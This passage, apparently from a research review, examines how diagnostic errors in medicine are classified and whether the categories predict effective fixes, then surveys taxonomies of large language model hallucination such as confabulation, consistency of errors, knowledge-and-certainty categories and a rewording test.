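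Unlike Graber's, the study also included patients who received the right diagnosis. Doctors made the same mix of mistakes, slips, lapses and violations whether or not the patient was misdiagnosed or harmed, but the number of faults averaged 4.7 per patient with a diagnostic error and 1.9 per patient without one. Finding a particular kind of fault in a misdiagnosed patient's record is therefore weak evidence that it caused the misdiagnosis. Because Graber and colleagues studied only errors, they could not check how often premature closure occurs in correctly diagnosed cases. It may be common there too, since a doctor who stops at the first plausible diagnosis will often be right.

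Interviews also have limits. The reviewers read the records about four months after the patients went home, so the doctors were explaining old decisions. Zwaan and colleagues acknowledge that some doctors may have given answers that made them look better. Even an honest doctor may not know why they made a decision. According to *Selective processing of clinical information related to correct and incorrect diagnoses*, an eye-tracking study, clinicians reason quickly and partly unconsciously, so they are not fully aware of the steps they take.

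### Can reviewers name the bias?

Many explanations of diagnostic error name a specific cognitive bias, such as premature closure or anchoring (staying with an initial diagnosis despite evidence against it). The Pennsylvania review suggests biases that might explain the errors in several short incident reports. One report describes a patient who came to an emergency department with chest pain and went home after a normal stress test. The patient returned the next day with a blue, mottled leg, and doctors found an extensive blood clot. The review lists anchoring, premature closure and the representativeness heuristic (matching a patient to a typical picture of a disease) as possible causes, but the report contains no evidence that favours one over the others.

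In *Is bias in the eye of the beholder?* (2017), Zwaan, Monteiro and colleagues tested whether physicians can identify such biases consistently. They recruited 37 generalist physicians from the Society to Improve Diagnosis in Medicine, who could be expected to know the common biases. Each physician read eight ambiguous cases and chose from a list the biases they thought were present. The ending implied that the diagnosis was correct in half of the cases and wrong in the other half.

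The physicians named an average of 1.75 biases per case when the ending implied a correct diagnosis and 3.45 when it implied an error. They reported individual biases 73% to 125% more often when the ending implied an error. They also disagreed about which biases were present. Kappa for individual biases ranged from 0.000 to 0.044, which is little or no better than chance.

This is strong evidence against having outside reviewers assign specific biases from a case description. A field for "anchoring" in an incident database would mostly reflect who filled in the form and how the case ended. The members of a specialist society should have been better at the task than most hospital reviewers, although the ambiguous cases made it harder than it sometimes is in practice.

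The result does not show that clinicians are free of bias. Researchers can detect a bias by changing one feature of a case and comparing the answers of two groups, even if nobody can recognise it in an individual decision. The study demonstrated hindsight bias among the 37 physicians in this way, though no one could have shown that hindsight had caused any single response.

Reviewers may agree more often on broad groups than on specific biases, since two physicians who disagree about whether a doctor anchored or closed prematurely may both call the error cognitive. Still, the result makes premature closure's place at the top of Graber's list less certain, because Graber's team knew that all 100 diagnoses had been wrong, and physicians in the later study found twice as many biases under that condition. Premature closure is also an easy label to apply in hindsight, because almost any doctor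 who settled on a wrong diagnosis must have stopped looking for the right one.

### How a bad outcome changes the verdict

Hindsight also affects broader judgments about a clinician's work. Van Sassen, Mamede and colleagues (2025), in *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation*, asked 62 Dutch supervisors to grade doctors in training on six written cases. In one case, the doctor treated a breathless patient for pneumonia without considering a pulmonary embolism. The case had two versions in which the doctor's reasoning was identical, but the patient recovered on antibiotics in one and deteriorated because of an undiagnosed embolism in the other.

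Across the six cases, supervisors gave an average of 6.26 out of 10 after a good outcome and 5.25 after a bad one. The pass mark in the Netherlands is 6, so the outcome alone moved the average grade from a pass to a fail. Yet about 97% of the supervisors' comments concerned the diagnostic process rather than the outcome, so on their own they would have looked like an assessment of the doctor's reasoning.

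A worse outcome can also shift attention from the system to the individual. In *Investigators are human too*, Lea, Budworth and colleagues (2025) gave 212 people three hospital incidents with the findings of an investigation. The events and contributing factors stayed the same, but the outcome for the patient varied between little or no harm, severe harm and death. On a five-point scale, participants rated staff responsibility at 2.99 after little or no harm and 3.25 after a death. They also chose more punitive recommendations after a death, 67 compared with 42.

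The change in responsibility ratings was small, and participants did not choose between system and cognitive causes. But a reviewer who holds staff more responsible after a death could easily favour a cognitive label. Expertise in patient safety reduced the effect but did not remove it. Among the 41 experts, 10 chose a punitive recommendation when the patient died, compared with 6 when there was little or no harm.

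### Agreement on broader categories

The table compares how well reviewers agreed on several kinds of judgment. It includes *Factors contributing to patient safety incidents in primary care*, a French study of incidents of all kinds, not only diagnostic errors.

| What reviewers had to decide | Study | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Broad type of contributing factor (between investigators) | *Factors contributing to patient safety incidents in primary care* | 0.685 |
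| Stage at which the diagnostic process failed | Schiff and colleagues, 2009 | 0.58 |
| Whether the diagnosis was correct | Zwaan and colleagues, 2012 | 0.51 |
| Whether a diagnostic error occurred | Marx and colleagues | 0.43 |
| Whether the work-up had a fault | Zwaan and colleagues, 2012 | 0.28 |
| Broad type of contributing factor (investigators and an expert) | *Factors contributing to patient safety incidents in primary care* | 0.028 |
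| Which cognitive biases were present | *Is bias in the eye of the beholder?* | 0.000 to 0.044 |

These figures are only roughly comparable, partly because kappa tends to be low when one answer is much more common than the others. In the study by Marx and colleagues, for example, most patients had no error, and Gwet's AC1, a measure designed for such lopsided data, gave 0.84 for the same judgments.

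With that caution, the table suggests that reviewers can agree moderately well on where a process failed, but hardly at all on which bias was responsible. In the French study, however, investigators agreed well with each other on broad categories but barely agreed with an outside expert. People who work together may develop a shared way of applying the categories that outsiders don't follow. High agreement within one hospital's team therefore doesn't show that another hospital would classify the same errors in the same way.

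None of these figures measures agreement on Graber's three groups. Reviewers would probably agree more often when choosing between "system" and "cognitive" than when choosing between biases, but these studies do not establish that.

Staff may also disagree about a cause because naming it implies who is responsible. At the hospital described in *Analysis and actions after laboratory errors in a Chinese university hospital*, physicians often blamed errors on failures in the laboratory. To settle these disputes, managers divided errors into cognitive and non-cognitive. Cognitive errors are those caused by gaps in knowledge or flawed processing of information, such as choosing the wrong test after misreading a guideline. Mislabelling a specimen through inattention counts as non-cognitive. The definition may work well locally, but the hospital's count of cognitive errors could not be compared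 with Graber's, because Graber's scheme distinguishes cognitive causes from system-related and no-fault ones.

### Newer ways of recording causes

Researchers can avoid guessing at a doctor's thoughts by recording the situations in which errors recur. Schiff, Volodarskaya and colleagues reviewed 836 diagnostic errors, mostly from malpractice claims and discussions with specialists. They coded each case for where the process failed and for what made the diagnosis difficult, using up to three codes of each kind. From these cases they drew up 661 disease-specific "pitfalls" and 21 general ones.

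One pitfall is a breast lump in a patient whose mammogram looks normal. The doctor may wrongly conclude that the result rules out cancer. The clinic may also have failed to tell the radiology department about the lump, so the patient received a routine screening mammogram instead of a more detailed diagnostic one. Reviewers can record that a lump and a normal mammogram occurred together without first deciding whether the fault was cognitive or system-related. They then know where to add a safeguard, but not which of the possible faults it needs to catch.

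Other researchers have replaced the division between system and cognitive causes with a longer list. Yen, Epling and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safer Diagnoses*, sort contributing factors into six areas: the people involved, their tasks, their technology and tools, the organisation, the physical environment, and outside influences such as regulation and insurance. They list cognitive bias under people but describe how short consultations, staff shortages and noise can make it worse. They also note that diagnostic software may prevent premature closure by suggesting alternatives, but can also encourage doctors to trust the computer too readily. Prodoehl, Mercuri and colleagues, in *Understanding Diagnostic Failure in Temporomandibular Disorders*, take a similar approach to jaw-joint disorders, with five interacting areas.

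These frameworks describe real errors more accurately than a single cause would, and they can remind an investigator to look beyond the doctor. But they don't make it easier to decide what caused a particular error. Yen and colleagues point out that electronic health records often fail to capture communication, bias and workload, so a reviewer may have six areas to consider but evidence about only two or three. *Two decades of diagnostic safety research* (2025) describes Schiff's list of seven stages as widely used, but the list has a similar limitation because it mainly locates failures without explaining them.

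*Beyond Individual Fault* (2026), which proposes a framework for legal liability in obstetrics, tries to limit hindsight bias by changing the order of the review. Reviewers must work out what information the clinicians had, how uncertain it was and what reasonable alternatives existed before they ask whether anyone fell short of professional standards. This order may help, but just asking reviewers to reflect probably won't be enough. Van Sassen and colleagues had the supervisors in their study write detailed feedback and then grade each case again, and the grades did not change significantly.

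## Do different causes of diagnostic error respond to different fixes?

Reviewers often disagree about why a particular doctor went wrong, but researchers can test explanations on groups of doctors. If bias causes many diagnostic errors, teaching doctors to recognise it should reduce those errors. If the usual cause is missing knowledge, teaching doctors more about the diseases should work better. If a clinic loses track of test results, a better tracking system should help, but neither kind of teaching will help much.

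These trials provide imperfect evidence about what causes errors, because a fix can work whatever the cause. A second radiologist may catch a misread scan whether the first one was tired, poorly trained or interrupted. Still, trials can show whether naming the cause of an error helps a hospital choose a fix.

### The case for teaching doctors about bias

Pat Croskerry, a Canadian emergency physician, is the best-known advocate of "debiasing", or training doctors to resist bias. He starts from dual-process theory, which divides thinking into a fast, automatic intuitive mode that relies on rules of thumb and a slow, deliberate analytical mode. He accepts that intuition usually serves doctors well and that analysis can also fail. But he argues that intuition fails in predictable ways, that doctors are as prone to this as anyone else, and that many cannot see it in themselves. Switching to analysis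 before settling on a diagnosis gives a doctor a chance to catch the mistake, so he thinks doctors should learn the common biases, the situations that tend to trigger them, and ways to interrupt them.

*Demystifying cognitive bias in the diagnostic process for frontline clinicians and educators* (Cunningham, Cook and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of anchoring. A patient who has lost weight mentions a new diet and exercise routine, and the doctor accepts that explanation. The patient also has tremors, frequent bowel motions and trouble tolerating heat, which together suggest an overactive thyroid. If the doctor already knows those signs, another lecture on the thyroid will not help, but a habit of actively ruling alternatives in and out might.

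### Norman's reply

Geoffrey Norman, who studies medical education at McMaster University, disputes both the explanation and the remedy. Experienced doctors rely more on intuition than beginners do, yet they generally make fewer errors. Norman attributes this to their greater knowledge of diseases and past patients. In *Dual process models of clinical reasoning* (2024), Norman, Pelaccia and colleagues go further and claim that errors in both intuitive and analytical thinking come from "lack of access to the appropriate knowledge", not from faulty processing.

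Norman's group reviewed the trials in 2017 and found little support for general advice to think harder. In three experiments, some doctors were told to be careful and thorough and others to go as fast as they could, and the two groups were equally accurate. In another experiment, doctors in training could go back over any case they had just diagnosed. About half of their diagnoses were wrong, but they changed only 8% of the wrong ones. Doctors who don't realise they have made an error have little reason to use the extra time.

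Debiasing courses did no better. Doctors in training learned to define biases and sometimes to spot them in a video, but most of the studies didn't measure whether they then diagnosed better. Three studies did, two with medical students on emergency placements and one with trainee family doctors, and none found an improvement. Norman's group also cite a direct comparison of two checklists. A list of 25 possible diagnoses for the case improved accuracy, while a checklist that asked doctors about their thinking, such as whether they had considered the flaws of mental shortcuts, had no significant benefit.

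O'Sullivan and Schofield (2019), in *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*, later tested a prompt with the mnemonic "SLOW". They randomly assigned volunteers from the UK, Ireland and North America to diagnose online cases designed to induce bias, with or without the tool. According to *Diagnostic Reboot*, which proposes a different way of rethinking a case, the trial found no difference in accuracy. Monash Health (2020), an Australian health service that reviewed the debiasing literature, adds that in interviews the tool subjectively seemed to improve the quality of doctors' thinking.

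### What supporters of debiasing can answer

Three trials of debiasing courses are too few to rule out a useful effect, and other results are more encouraging. *10 tips for clinical educators in designing and delivering learning experiences* describes an experiment in which final-year medical students worked through five cases with common biases built in. Students who had learned about bias did significantly better than the comparison group, although the researchers did not assign them at random. Monash Health reports that more than two-thirds of debiasing interventions in health care were at least partly effective, but warns that the studies differ widely and have weaknesses in their methods. *Cognitive Errors and Debiasing* (Ginsburg, 2025), a lecture for first-year trainees in emergency medicine, also describes the evidence as mixed but tending to show a benefit.

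The strongest recent support for debiasing lessons comes from outside medicine. Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases*, found 54 randomised trials of such lessons, with 10,941 participants. The lessons reduced students' likelihood of committing biases by 0.26 standard deviations, which would put the average trained student ahead of about 60% of untrained ones. But the trials mostly measured performance on the kind of task the lesson had targeted. Every trial had a high or unclear risk of producing a misleading result, and Swaryandini and colleagues leave open whether the skill carries over to decisions outside the classroom. A medical student could therefore learn to avoid a bias in an exercise and still misdiagnose patients as often as before.

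Cunningham and colleagues concede that growing awareness of bias has not yet reduced clinicians' errors. They suggest that teaching about bias may not have reached enough frontline doctors, since many training programmes have no module on clinical reasoning. That could explain why errors remain common in hospitals, but not why the doctors and students who took debiasing courses in Norman's three trials did no better.

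Reviews of teaching in general can't settle the dispute. *How and When Should Clinical Reasoning Be Taught in Undergraduate Medicine*, one of the newest reviews, pooled six randomised trials and found that teaching clinical reasoning improved students' results. But the courses and their effects varied widely, and 46 of the 50 studies in the review reported at least one positive result, which raised concern that unsuccessful courses had gone unpublished.

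### Reflection and checklists

Both sides can claim deliberate reflection as their kind of fix. In deliberate reflection, a doctor makes a first diagnosis, then lists the findings that support it, the findings that count against it, and any that should be present but are missing. The doctor does the same for each alternative and judges which is most likely. *Effect of availability bias and reflective reasoning on diagnostic accuracy* (2010) tested this on Dutch doctors training in internal medicine. Seeing one disease made them more likely to diagnose it in later patients with similar symptoms, an effect called availability bias. Reflecting on the cases reduced the effect.

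Croskerry's side holds that reflection works because it brings in the analytical mode, while Norman's side holds that it makes doctors retrieve knowledge they already have but did not use. If Norman is right, reflection should do little for beginners on hard cases, since they have less to retrieve. *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students* reports results consistent with this. The students kept their first diagnosis in 83% of cases, and when they changed it, they were as likely to abandon a correct answer as to correct a wrong one. *Dual-process cognitive interventions to enhance diagnostic reasoning* (Lambe, O'Reilly and Kelly, 2016) had earlier found consistent benefits from two methods: reflection, and cognitive forcing, in which a rule or prompt makes the doctor stop and consider alternatives.

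Checklists have a mixed record. *Why verifying diagnostic decisions with a checklist can help* cites experiments in which clinicians made fewer errors when they used one to check their reading of an electrocardiogram or their examination of a heart valve. The relative benefit was similar for beginners and experts. But the systematic review *Strategies to reduce diagnostic errors* includes a trial in which a checklist of symptoms was no better than usual care.

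*Effect on diagnostic accuracy of cognitive reasoning tools for the workplace setting* (2022) combined 29 controlled experiments on such tools, with 2,732 participants. Without the three studies that trained people with the tool beforehand, the average gain in accuracy was 0.20 standard deviations. The average doctor or student with a tool would then do better than about 58% of those without one. The researchers found nothing that distinguished the larger gains from the smaller ones. A hospital could reasonably adopt such a tool on this evidence, but knowing the cause of its diagnostic errors would not help it choose between tools.

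### Training doctors to tell similar diseases apart

Mamede, de Carvalho-Filho and colleagues (2020), in *'Immunising' physicians against availability bias in diagnostic reasoning*, deliberately created a bias and tested whether knowledge could counter it. They recruited 91 second-year internal medicine trainees from eight Brazilian teaching hospitals. Each trainee spent two hours on written cases of diseases that cause either jaundice or chronic diarrhoea, without being taught about bias. For every case, the trainee compared the possible diagnoses, listed the findings that distinguish them, and checked those findings against a list from four experts.

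A week later, in what they believed was a separate study, the doctors judged several cases that came with a diagnosis. Each doctor saw one case of either viral hepatitis, which causes jaundice, or inflammatory bowel disease, which causes diarrhoea. They then diagnosed six new patients. Three resembled the hepatitis case and three resembled the bowel case, but all six had other diseases. A doctor who had just seen hepatitis might therefore diagnose it again in a patient whose jaundice had a different cause.

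The table gives the average scores, where 1 means every diagnosis was correct. The paper calls some doctors "non-immunised", but they had also trained, on the other group of diseases, so the rows below show whether doctors had trained on the diseases they were diagnosing.

| Training on this group of diseases | After seeing a look-alike case | Without seeing one |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.40 | 0.41 |
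| No | 0.24 | 0.36 |

Among doctors who had just seen a look-alike case, the training raised the score by 0.16 (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.27). Without a look-alike case, the gain was 0.05, which could be due to chance. Doctors without the relevant training gave the look-alike diagnosis twice as often as those with it (an average of 0.60 times in three cases, compared with 0.30).

This experiment supports part of each side's argument. Croskerry is right that a bias can cause errors, since a single irrelevant case was enough to mislead doctors. But the remedy was the kind Norman recommends, and it worked only for the diseases the doctors had studied. Training on jaundice did not protect them from misdiagnosing diarrhoea, whereas a general skill of resisting bias should have helped with both.

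*Specific Disease Knowledge as Predictor of Susceptibility to Availability Bias* supports the same conclusion. In a similar experiment with 62 doctors at a Dutch hospital, those who knew more of the distinguishing features averaged 0.35 biased diagnoses out of a possible four, while those who knew fewer averaged 0.97. Here the researchers measured the doctors' existing knowledge instead of teaching it, so the more knowledgeable doctors may have differed in other ways.

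The Brazilian result is promising, but the study used written cases, covered one bias and two groups of diseases, and tested the doctors after one week. Even with the training, the doctors scored only 0.40 on deliberately difficult cases. Mamede and colleagues expect that doctors would need repeated sessions to keep the benefit, and that experienced doctors might gain less. There is less evidence from clinical practice. *Strategies to reduce diagnostic errors* reports that one continuing education programme between primary-care doctors and neurosurgeons cut diagnostic errors by 77%. The programme also introduced a standard questionnaire, so the training may not account for the whole reduction.

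### A system fix for missed follow-up

Some diagnoses are delayed even though a doctor ordered the right test, because nobody acts on the abnormal result. AJMC's *Study Shows Promise for EHR-Based Algorithm in Reducing Cancer Diagnostic Delays* describes a year-long randomised trial of a system for catching these delays, involving 72 primary-care providers at two sites. Computers searched electronic records for findings that could indicate lung, colorectal or prostate cancer and had no recorded follow-up. Staff then read each flagged record to confirm the delay, emailed the patient's provider and telephoned if necessary.

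In the trial of 1,256 patients, those with a possible sign of colorectal cancer waited a median of 104 days for a diagnostic evaluation with the safety net and 200 days without it. The wait was also shorter for prostate cancer, at 144 days compared with 192, but the difference for lung cancer was not statistically significant. Even 104 days is a long wait for someone who may have cancer, and the trial measured time to evaluation, so it does not show whether fewer patients died. In a later paper, Singh and his colleagues again credit the combination of searching records and telling doctors with speeding up evaluation.

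A doctor who fails to follow up an abnormal result may have forgotten it, never received it or wrongly thought it harmless. In each case, the safety net's email gives someone another chance to act. A reviewer using Graber's scheme might put these failures in different groups, but the same fix applies to all of them because they occur at the same point in the process. The safety net would not help a patient whose doctor never ordered a test, because the record would contain no abnormal result for the computer to find.

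Wider reviews also favour changes to systems, though partly because researchers have tested more of them. *Patient safety strategies targeted at diagnostic errors* (2013) found that interventions reduced diagnostic errors in 11 of 14 randomised trials. The evidence seemed strongest for technology such as text-message alerts, and for specific techniques such as adapting test equipment. *Interventions targeted at reducing diagnostic error* (Dave, Bui and colleagues, 2021) updated that review with studies from 2012 to 2019 that measured patient outcomes. Of its 20 studies, 18 reported an improvement, but only three of those were randomised trials, which tested a technique, a technology and a more structured process. Dave and colleagues call for more trials of education and staffing changes, so the lack of proof for those approaches does not mean that they failed.

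### What hospitals do after finding a cause

Hospitals often investigate serious incidents with root cause analysis, which traces an incident back to the conditions behind it and recommends changes. The US Department of Veterans Affairs has a widely used scale for rating these recommendations. Strong ones, such as redesigning equipment or simplifying a process, make the error harder to commit and don't rely on people's memory. Medium ones include checklists and revised policies. Weak ones, such as most training, rely on staff to behave differently.

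Bowditch, Molloy and colleagues (2025), in *Do patient safety incident investigations align with systems thinking?*, applied the scale to 300 investigations from Australian health services, 18% of which concerned diagnosis or assessment. They rated 43% of the recommendations weak and 51% medium, leaving about 6% strong. One strong recommendation was to alter an electronic form so that only sufficiently senior doctors could change the criteria for calling an emergency team. A weak one was to make sure the relevant department heard about the lessons.

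The pattern also appears outside Australia. Lea, Lawton and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the “Black Box” of Recommendation Generation*, collected 4,579 recommendations from hospitals in six countries and territories and classed fewer than 7% as strong. Only 16 were forcing functions, which physically or electronically prevent an unsafe action, while 306 adjusted a policy or guideline.

These ratings predict how well an action should work, and hospitals rarely check whether it did. The scale can also mislead, since it would probably rate Mamede's two-hour exercise as weak because it is a form of training, even though the exercise improved diagnoses in a randomised trial. Most recommendations rated strong have no such evidence. The scale is more convincing as a warning about vague training than as a ranking of every possible fix.

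It is harder to tell whether hospitals' recommendations followed from the causes they had named. None of the 11 studies that Lea and colleagues reviewed reported using a particular method to get from causes to recommendations. In the Australian sample, 23% of investigations named no contributing factor, and Bowditch and colleagues report that 10% lacked any factors or recommendations. If those 10% had neither, about 13% of investigations recommended a change without naming a contributing factor.

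Bowditch and colleagues labelled the factors that investigators did name, and 47% of the labels concerned people, more than any other part of the system. They argue that this focus on people led to the weak recommendations. That is plausible, since an investigator who blames a doctor's decision will tend to suggest retraining. But Bowditch and colleagues counted causes and recommendations separately and did not test whether the investigations that blamed people produced the weaker recommendations. The label "people" also covers communication within a team and the patient's own condition, so it is broader than Graber's cognitive group.

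Even so, Bowditch and colleagues could sort the incidents reliably by type, such as a fall, a medication error or a diagnostic problem. Two researchers who independently classified 40 reports agreed almost perfectly (kappa 0.95). The hospitals struggled to get from a description of what had happened to a change that would prevent it.

### Which distinctions changed the choice of fix

Knowing where the process failed was useful in the cancer trial, because a missing follow-up could be found by searching the records, without knowing what the doctor had been thinking. In the Brazilian trial, it was useful to know which diseases the doctor had confused, because only training on those diseases helped.

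The distinction between bias and missing knowledge was less useful for choosing a remedy than the dispute between Croskerry and Norman would suggest. Mamede and colleagues knew bias had caused the extra errors because they had induced it, yet the effective remedy was knowledge. A hospital that chose bias training because bias had caused its errors would have chosen the approach with weaker evidence.

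There is even less support for choosing fixes according to finer distinctions between biases. *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies* argues that the two need different remedies. For anchoring, it suggests delaying the final decision or starting with several hypotheses. For confirmation bias, which is favouring evidence for what one already believes, it suggests looking for evidence against the leading diagnosis. These remedies overlap, since both make the doctor consider alternatives. A hospital would also struggle to tell which remedy suited its own errors, because the specialists in Zwaan's study could not agree on which biases were present.

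None of these trials tested both kinds of fix on both kinds of error, so they cannot show that system and cognitive errors need different fixes. A trial that did so could follow Mamede's design, which crossed two kinds of training with two groups of diseases. When exposed to bias, the doctors did better only on the diseases that matched their training. A similar trial could give record searches to some clinics and disease training to others, then count both the abnormal results that nobody followed up and the diseases that doctors confused in each group. If each fix reduced only the kind of error it targeted, hospitals would have good reason to record the two separately.

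## How are hallucinations sorted, and do the categories predict what fixes them?

Researchers can check directly whether a category of error predicts what will correct it by putting the same question to a model before and after a fix. Most categories of hallucination only describe how an answer is wrong. Two newer schemes try to sort errors by cause, and their developers have tested some of the resulting predictions.

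### Sorting by what the answer contradicts

One long-standing distinction is based on how the answer relates to a document supplied with the question. Brunello illustrates it with a question about what colour an apple can be and a source text that lists green, yellow and red. An answer that apples can only be blue is an intrinsic hallucination, because it contradicts the source. An answer that all apples are delicious is extrinsic, because the source neither supports nor contradicts it. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) gives a medical example of an intrinsic hallucination, in which an article reports that the US Food and Drug Administration approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019 and a model's summary states that the agency rejected it.

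Many questions come without a document, so researchers added a distinction between factuality and faithfulness. A factuality hallucination conflicts with what people know about the world or makes a claim that nobody can verify. A faithfulness hallucination departs from the user's instructions, the supplied text or the model's own reasoning. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, sorts errors this way. The examples in the table come from Brunello.

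| Group | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | Contradicts known facts | Yuri Gagarin was the first person to land on the Moon |
| Factuality | Cannot be verified | Unicorns lived in Atlantis around 10,000 BC |
| Faithfulness | Ignores the instruction | The user asks for a Spanish translation of "What is the capital of France?" and the model answers that it is Paris |
| Faithfulness | Contradicts the supplied text | The text gives the Eiffel Tower's height as 1,083 feet and the model gives it as 1,083 metres |
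| Faithfulness | Contradicts its own reasoning | The model works out that Nick has 3 apples left, then adds 2 more to 6 and gets 8 |

Researchers have also redefined the older terms. In the HalluLens benchmark, as described in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026), an intrinsic hallucination lacks support in the information supplied with the question, and an extrinsic one lacks support in what the model should have learned from its training text. The claim that all apples are delicious, which was extrinsic under the older definitions, would be intrinsic under these. Researchers using different definitions could therefore report different rates of extrinsic hallucination even if they agreed about what was wrong with each answer.

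Annotators can apply all these categories by comparing an answer with a reference. But like "missed", "wrong" and "delayed", the categories describe the result, not its cause. If the nurse's assistant retrieves a page warning against combining the two drugs but answers that they are safe together, an annotator would record a contradiction of the supplied text. The label would be the same whether the model misread the warning, overlooked it in a long page or repeated older information from its training text.

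The categories also ignore confidence. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) points out that annotators give the same label to a well-hedged claim that the reader discounts and a confident one that the reader acts on. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) similarly criticises benchmarks that grade only whether an answer is correct.

Some surveys also list causes. Brunello describes a scheme that separates faults in the model, in its use of retrieved documents and in its token-by-token production of text. Cossio groups causes into data, model and prompt. Investigators can use these lists as reminders of where to look, but they still have to work out which cause produced a particular answer.

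### Three meanings of "confabulation"

In medicine, confabulation refers to false statements that some patients with brain damage make to fill gaps in their memory, without meaning to deceive. AI researchers and officials have borrowed the word in at least three ways.

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, use "confabulation" for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random numbers used in decoding. In their example, a model given identical instructions sometimes correctly named the target of the cancer drug sotorasib as KRAS G12C and sometimes incorrectly named it as KRAS G12D. They exclude errors that a model makes consistently because it learned them from faulty training text.

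The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), from the US standards agency NIST, has a much broader definition. It covers any false content a system presents confidently, as well as output that departs from the prompt or contradicts the system's earlier statements.

In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) use "hallucination" only for confident errors that no rewording of the question corrects. That definition excludes the sotorasib answers, even though Yarin Gal of the University of Oxford worked on both papers. The table assumes that the model never hedges.

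| Answers when the question is repeated or reworded | Farquhar and colleagues | NIST | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sometimes right, sometimes wrong | Confabulation | Confabulation, whenever the answer is wrong | Semantic illusion, if the original answer was wrong |
| Always wrong, with varying answers | Confabulation | Confabulation | Confabulation |
| Always wrong, with the same answer | Consistent error, not confabulation | Confabulation | Confabulation |

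These differences affect the choice of fix. Farquhar and colleagues detect confabulations by asking a question several times, grouping the answers by meaning and measuring how much the meanings vary. That method would miss a false answer that the model repeats every time, though Kim and colleagues would call it a confabulation. Newer work has not settled on one meaning of "confabulation". For example, *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* uses the word much as Farquhar and colleagues do.

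### Consistent and inconsistent errors

*Rethinking Hallucinations* (Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi, 2026) gives a medical example of why consistency matters. A multiple-choice question describes a woman who is 28 weeks pregnant and has a fever and joint pain, and whose doctors are testing for Lyme disease. Two versions of Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, chose the same wrong drug. When the researchers shuffled the options, the basic version switched between answers, while the version trained to follow instructions kept choosing tetracycline, which has known risks in pregnancy.

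A benchmark would count one error for each model. Asking the question again would expose the basic version's error, but the other model would answer tetracycline again. Someone would have to check its answer against an outside source to catch the error.

Average scores can hide this difference. On Med-HALT, the medical benchmark that contains the question, several models changed their answers to more than half of the questions when the options were shuffled. The models' overall accuracy barely changed, because gains on some questions cancelled out losses on others. Ganesh and colleagues therefore classify a correct answer that depends on the order of the options as "randomness", together with the inconsistent wrong answers. This captures some of the lucky guesses that would count as successes in an ordinary score.

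### Sorting by knowledge and certainty

Consistency alone doesn't show whether a model has the correct fact. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) sorts factual errors into four categories, based on whether the model has the fact and how certain it is of its answer.

| | High certainty | Low certainty |
|---|---|---|
| The model has the fact | Certainty misalignment | Hesitation |
| The model lacks the fact | Uninformed guess | Informed hedging |

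Certainty here is a measurement, such as the probability the model gives to the first token of its answer, and does not depend on the answer's wording. An error can count as "informed hedging" even if the user sees a flat statement, so confident false outputs can fall into any of the four categories.

To test for knowledge, the researchers asked each model every question six times, once using the most probable tokens and five times with some randomness. They counted a fact as known if all six answers matched the reference answer and as unknown if none did. They set aside the questions in between, which were less than 6% of the total. For the three models tested, which had 7 to 9 billion parameters, about two-thirds of the answers counted as known in TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and about a third in Natural Questions, a set of general factual questions.

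The researchers then changed the text around the question to see whether the models would get the known facts wrong. They asked for accuracy in some prompts, imitated a hesitant user in others, and included typing errors in others. The models got between 3% and 14% of the known facts wrong, depending on the model, the questions and the prompt. For example, Llama 3.1 8B had correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but answered "Arctic fox" when told to be truthful and meticulously accurate.

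The researchers checked these categories with steering, which changes a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer. They averaged the activations for correct answers (F) and for hallucinated ones (H), then used the difference to adjust the activations (E) during a new answer:

E′ = E + α(F − H)

The number α sets the strength of the steering. Steering supplies no facts about the question, so it should help mainly when the model already has the answer. Consistent with this, it corrected up to 22% of errors on known facts but less than 8% of errors on unknown ones.

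This is good evidence that the six-answer test identifies errors that are easier to correct, although steering left most errors of both kinds uncorrected. It is weaker evidence that the model lacked the other facts, because, as Simhi and colleagues acknowledge, a model may store a fact and still consistently fail to produce it. They also deliberately caused the errors on known facts by changing a prompt that had worked six times out of six. Such errors may be easier to reverse than those that occur in ordinary use.

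The categories also apply only to the model tested. On questions about facts that two models had both stored, the ones they got wrong overlapped by only 9% to 16%. An engineer who finds that one assistant had stored a fact but failed to use it can't assume the same about a competitor's assistant that gives the same wrong answer.

Sorting errors by certainty also predicted where some fixes would fail. Between 9% and 43% of the errors on known facts were made with high certainty, and methods that withhold uncertain answers did much worse on these errors than on hallucinations in general. This is true almost by definition, since a filter for low certainty tends to miss high-certainty errors. Classifiers trained on the model's internal activations caught more of them, which is a more useful finding.

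### The rewording test

Kim and colleagues define hallucination as a confident error, meaning an error in a response that does not explicitly express uncertainty. They then ask whether any equivalent version of the question gets the correct answer.

The original prompt is c₀. The other test conditions combine rewordings of the question, different instructions, such as a request for a short answer, and different decoding settings. None of them may add a hint. Under each condition c, the model's response r(c) is correct, wrong or an expression of uncertainty. If the response to c₀ is correct, the question does not count as an error. Otherwise, it gets one of three labels:

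- **Semantic illusion (SI):** at least one response is correct. ∃c: correct(r(c)) = 1
- **Expressed uncertainty (UNK):** no response is correct, but at least one admits doubt. ∀c: correct(r(c)) = 0, and ∃c: unc(r(c)) = 1
- **Confabulation (CF):** every response is wrong and none admits doubt. ∀c: correct(r(c)) = 0 and unc(r(c)) = 0

The term "semantic illusion" comes from psychology. People often answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, even though they know it was Noah's ark.

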